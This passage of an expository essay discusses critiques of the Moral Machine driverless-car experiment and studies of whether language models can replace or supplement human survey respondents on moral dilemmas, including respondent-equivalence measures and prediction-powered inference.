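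Furey and Hill fear that the project, by drawing attention to rare dilemmas, makes people think they must choose between a moral car and one that protects their family. Human error causes most accidents, so they expect driverless cars to save many lives even if the cars handle every trolley-style case badly. Any delay in adopting them would then lead to far more deaths than a wrong answer to a dilemma.

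They offer no measurements of the project's effect on public attitudes. They point out that interest in the ethics of driverless cars rose sharply around the time the website opened in 2016, but that doesn't show the website made people less willing to use the cars. The 2021 survey found that descriptions of crashes make people less willing, so the concern is plausible, but the survey didn't test the Moral Machine.

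Visitors strongly favoured pedestrians who crossed legally, which resembles the seatbelt case, so it is also too strong to claim that the project evokes only the intuition that numbers matter. But the dilemmas do leave out family ties, and a policy learned from them could represent a duty to one's own passengers only as a general weight for being inside the car.

The project's defenders answer that simplification makes the experiment informative, because varying a few features at a time shows which ones affect people's judgments. Awad and colleagues add that researchers can only ask about hypothetical choices before the cars are widely available, and that their large sample let them weigh nine features against each other when most surveys can handle only a few. These are good reasons to use the data to study moral psychology, but not necessarily to guide a car. The team itself warns in its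 article that simple trolley scenarios shouldn't distract from questions such as how driverless cars distribute risk on the road. A survey about risk might ask how much room a car should leave a cyclist when moving over brings it closer to an oncoming truck, which is the kind of decision cars make every day. It would have to describe small probabilities and different degrees of injury.

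## Can a language model stand in for respondents?

People answer questions slowly and expect to be paid, while a language model can quickly answer thousands of dilemmas in every wording a researcher can think of. It also starts with more knowledge than the learning programs in earlier sections. Its training text includes much of what people have written about right and wrong, so it has absorbed many common moral views before anyone asks it about a dilemma. Agrawal and colleagues' neural network had no such training and needed more than 100,000 answers to outperform a simple weighted sum.

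A researcher could use a model's answers to replace respondents or to supplement them. Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, say that replacement sometimes approximates human behaviour but is unreliable. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, recommend supplementing respondents and treating human answers as the gold standard, with the model's predictions as extra information that may or may not help.

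### How closely do models match people?

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts an encouraging early result in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. But a correlation can be that high because some scenarios describe much worse acts than others, so it doesn't show whether a model can predict how people split on a hard case.

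Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 models and model variants up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas each. The study measured how strongly nine factors, such as age and legality, affected each model's choices, and compared the results with those from people. A tenfold increase in a model's size reduced its distance from people by about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among small models.

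Takemoto doubts that memorization explains the results, because the models are unlikely to have seen these exact dilemmas. But the human averages were published in 2018, and a model that had learned them could do well on dilemmas it had never seen. A model that closely matched these averages would also reproduce any sampling bias in who visited the website.

Models tend to exaggerate people's preferences. Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and the summary in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) reports that they broadly shared people's priorities but tended to make more uncompromising decisions. If 75% of people would spare the young and a model does so every time, it agrees with the majority but overstates the preference by 25 percentage points.

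Models' judgments also match people's well in some prompt languages and poorly in others, according to *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), cited in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) covers everyday dilemmas instead of crashes. The researchers took 1,618 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and rewrote them so that models would be less likely to recognize them. Commenters had made 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per post. The researchers asked ten models for the same number of judgments on each dilemma, then compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of model responses that did. The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best GPT models, 28 for Claude models and 22 for a mixed panel of models.

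The models did well where people agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap between the models' answers and people's grew to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, because the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time. Chance explains only part of this gap, since two random groups of 32 people from an evenly split population would differ by about 10 points on average.

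These models date from 2025 or earlier. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of cases. They matched people's reasons less well. For questions about duties, the overlap between the principles that people and models selected was only 0.235, where 1 is a perfect match. The models' reasons resembled each other's more than they resembled people's. A system that learned from the models' reasons could therefore generalize differently from one that learned from people, even if both gave the same verdicts on the test cases.

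### Counting a model in respondents

A researcher can't tell from a gap in percentage points how many interviews a model could save. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) converts a model's accuracy into a number of people.

Suppose 40% of people would answer yes to a question, but a model playing random people says yes 60% of the time. A confidence interval based on a few simulated answers is wide enough to include 40%. With more simulated answers, the interval narrows around 60% and eventually excludes the truth. Huang and colleagues try this on many questions with known human results, and find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still include the human result often enough. (They widen all the intervals by a fixed factor and adjust the final number accordingly.)

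One study compares a language model to a call centre with a fixed number of hidden people, drawn at random from the population. Calling more often only gets you the same people's opinions again. On 385 questions about social and political opinions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the task was to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, each of the eight models tested was worth about 20 people or fewer.

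Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, use a simpler definition and test current models. A model is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of *r* random people. For a two-option question,

*r* = variance of one person's answer / model's average squared error.

If opinion is evenly split and a model is typically off by 10 points, this is 0.25/0.01 = 25.

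Bang and colleagues asked sixteen models to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer to a survey question. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models' estimates were as accurate as samples of 6 to 23 respondents, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5.2 did best at 23, with GPT-6 Astra close behind at 21. Assuming that every answer is equally popular was as accurate as a sample of 4 on these surveys. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49, but these polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

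The models in Russo and colleagues' study would score much lower. An average gap of 25 points means an average squared error of at least 0.0625, so the GPT models were worth at most four respondents per dilemma, or about five with a rough allowance for chance. A current model might do much better, especially if researchers asked it to estimate the split instead of repeatedly asking for its own verdict.

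Researchers can combine a model with *m* real respondents by counting its estimate as the answers of *r* extra people. If 60% of 50 respondents choose an option, and a model worth 25 respondents predicts 45%, the combined estimate is (50 × 60% + 25 × 45%)/75 = 55%. Averaged over many questions, these estimates are as accurate as those from *m* + *r* respondents. A model worth 23 people therefore adds almost half to a sample of 50, but a study that needs 738 respondents would still need 715.

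The average also hides large errors. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, so a designer can't rely on the model's average worth to judge how well it will do on one important dilemma.

Using more models hardly helps, because they make the same mistakes. All sixteen together were worth about 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best one alone. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. This is the problem of a shared culture again, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

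### Correcting a model with human answers

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human sample to measure and remove a model's bias. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain how it works for surveys. The researcher needs a random sample of people who answer the question, and a much larger file, such as census records, that describes people who don't. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both. The estimate is

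average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) among respondents.

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of the people in a census file would give a kidney to the younger patient. Among 200 real respondents, it predicts 72%, but only 60% choose the younger patient. The model is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the population is 70 − 12 = 58%. This is slightly below the respondents' 60% because, judging by their profiles, the sample included a few too many people who favour the young.

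A constant bias in the model cancels out. If it had predicted 20 points more for everyone, the estimate would be the same. What matters is the correlation ρ between the model's predictions and people's actual answers. If the large file is big enough and the predictions are scaled in the best way, *m* respondents become as informative as

*m* / (1 − ρ²)

respondents without a model. The table shows how many people a researcher would need to match the precision of 738 ordinary respondents. The last column is for a model that gives yes-or-no answers as varied as people's, which the researcher uses without scaling them down.

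| Correlation with people's answers | Respondents needed, predictions scaled | Respondents needed, predictions unscaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 141 | 148 |
| 0.7 | 377 | 443 |
| 0.5 | 554 | 738 |
| 0.2 | 709 | 1,181 |
| 0 | 738 | 1,476 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a well-scaled model saves only 4% of the interviews. Without scaling, using the model makes the estimate worse whenever the correlation is below 0.5, because the predictions add more noise than they remove.

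High correlations are unlikely for a single moral dilemma, because the model has to predict which option each person will choose. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men would spare the pedestrian, and a model predicts those chances. Its correlation with individual answers is only 0.1, which reduces the number of interviews needed by 1%. In the Moral Machine data, none of the six personal characteristics that Awad and colleagues tested made as large a difference to any of the nine preferences.

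A language model could help somewhat more in estimating how often people agree with a policy across many dilemmas. In an earlier example, agreement averaged 70% and varied between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 20 points. A model that perfectly predicted the split on every dilemma would have a correlation of 0.44 with individual answers and would save 19% of the interviews. The rest of the variation in answers comes from people disagreeing about the same dilemma.

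Wei and Zhu also found modest gains. They tested 83 questions from two large American surveys, one mostly about opinions and the other about health, using profiles that included age, education and income. The best language-model predictions helped as much as adding 2.8% more respondents when estimating average opinions, and 2.6% more when estimating average health outcomes. Conventional programs trained on earlier waves of the same surveys did better, with gains of 7.5% and 12.2%. But those programs need past answers to the same question, so a language model may still be useful for a new one. On self-rated health, GPT-5 mini predicted answers about as well as a conventional program trained on 1,000 people.

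Treating a model as *r* extra people can save more, but it requires more trust in the model. With 50 respondents and a model worth 23 more, the model's estimate gets about a third of the weight. If the model is 20 points off on a dilemma, the combined estimate will be about 6 points off on average. Prediction-powered inference would still be right on average, provided the respondents and the large file both represent the population.

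### Bias, variety and prompts

Language models are less accurate about people who write less online. Even the best model in Bang and colleagues' study was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents on surveys from Africa and Latin America and on a global collection of questions. Places with poor internet access are also mostly missing from the Moral Machine data, so a model is least able to fill the largest gaps in that data.

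A national poll result can improve a model's estimates for groups within the population. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of a country and 50% of its young people support a policy, but a poll finds that 70% of the country does. The model has probably underestimated young people's support too, so 60% is a better guess for them. With this kind of correction, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for twenty demographic and political groups in American polls were as accurate as polling 116 members of each group, up from 27. Including the national result in the prompt raised that to 163. This could reduce the cost of oversampling minorities, but it doesn't correct the model's errors about how a group differs from everyone else. The questions tested were also mostly about politics.

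Models draw on a narrower range of values than people do. In Russo and colleagues' study, the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the value mentions in models' explanations, compared with 35.2% in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions. The researchers then told models to reason from values sampled in the proportions people had used for similar topics, which improved alignment with people by 64.3%. This method supplements human answers, because it first requires a collection of people's reasons.

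Sensitivity to prompts is harder to assess. Bang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed a model's worth only slightly when averaged over many questions, but a single answer can still change. A researcher can reduce the risk by choosing a prompt in advance and testing it on dilemmas with known human answers.

Using models to find out which wordings affect people would be especially risky. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, depending on the model.

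### Would simulated answers be legitimate?

Unlike people taking a survey, simulated respondents can't refuse to take part, object to the question or change their minds after hearing the result, even if the simulation is perfectly accurate. The people they represent may never learn that anyone has counted their supposed opinions. Whoever controls the model could also change the outcome by retraining it or editing a prompt.

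Virtual democracy already lets models vote in people's place, but each voter model learns from answers that a particular person chose to give. That person can inspect the model and prefer something else, as one participant in the food-donation project did. A language model could work in a similar way. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that built simulations of 1,000 people from in-depth interviews. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Simulations like these, made with a person's permission and open to correction, have a much better claim to represent someone than a model given only their age and sex.

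The objection also matters more for some purposes than others. A commission that wants to anticipate public reactions needs an accurate forecast, which doesn't require anyone's consent. But if a survey's authority comes from having asked the public, replacing respondents with a model removes that authority. Supplementing their answers with model predictions, through prediction-powered inference, largely preserves it, because the estimate is centred on what people would answer and the model affects only its precision.

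If there is one correct moral rule, matching the public isn't the goal, and a model could in principle judge better than most people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* mentions a study in which participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of a representative sample of Americans and an expert ethicist. But those ratings show only that people found the reasoning convincing. A model trained on a culture's writing may also share its mistakes, and people from the same culture would have trouble noticing them.
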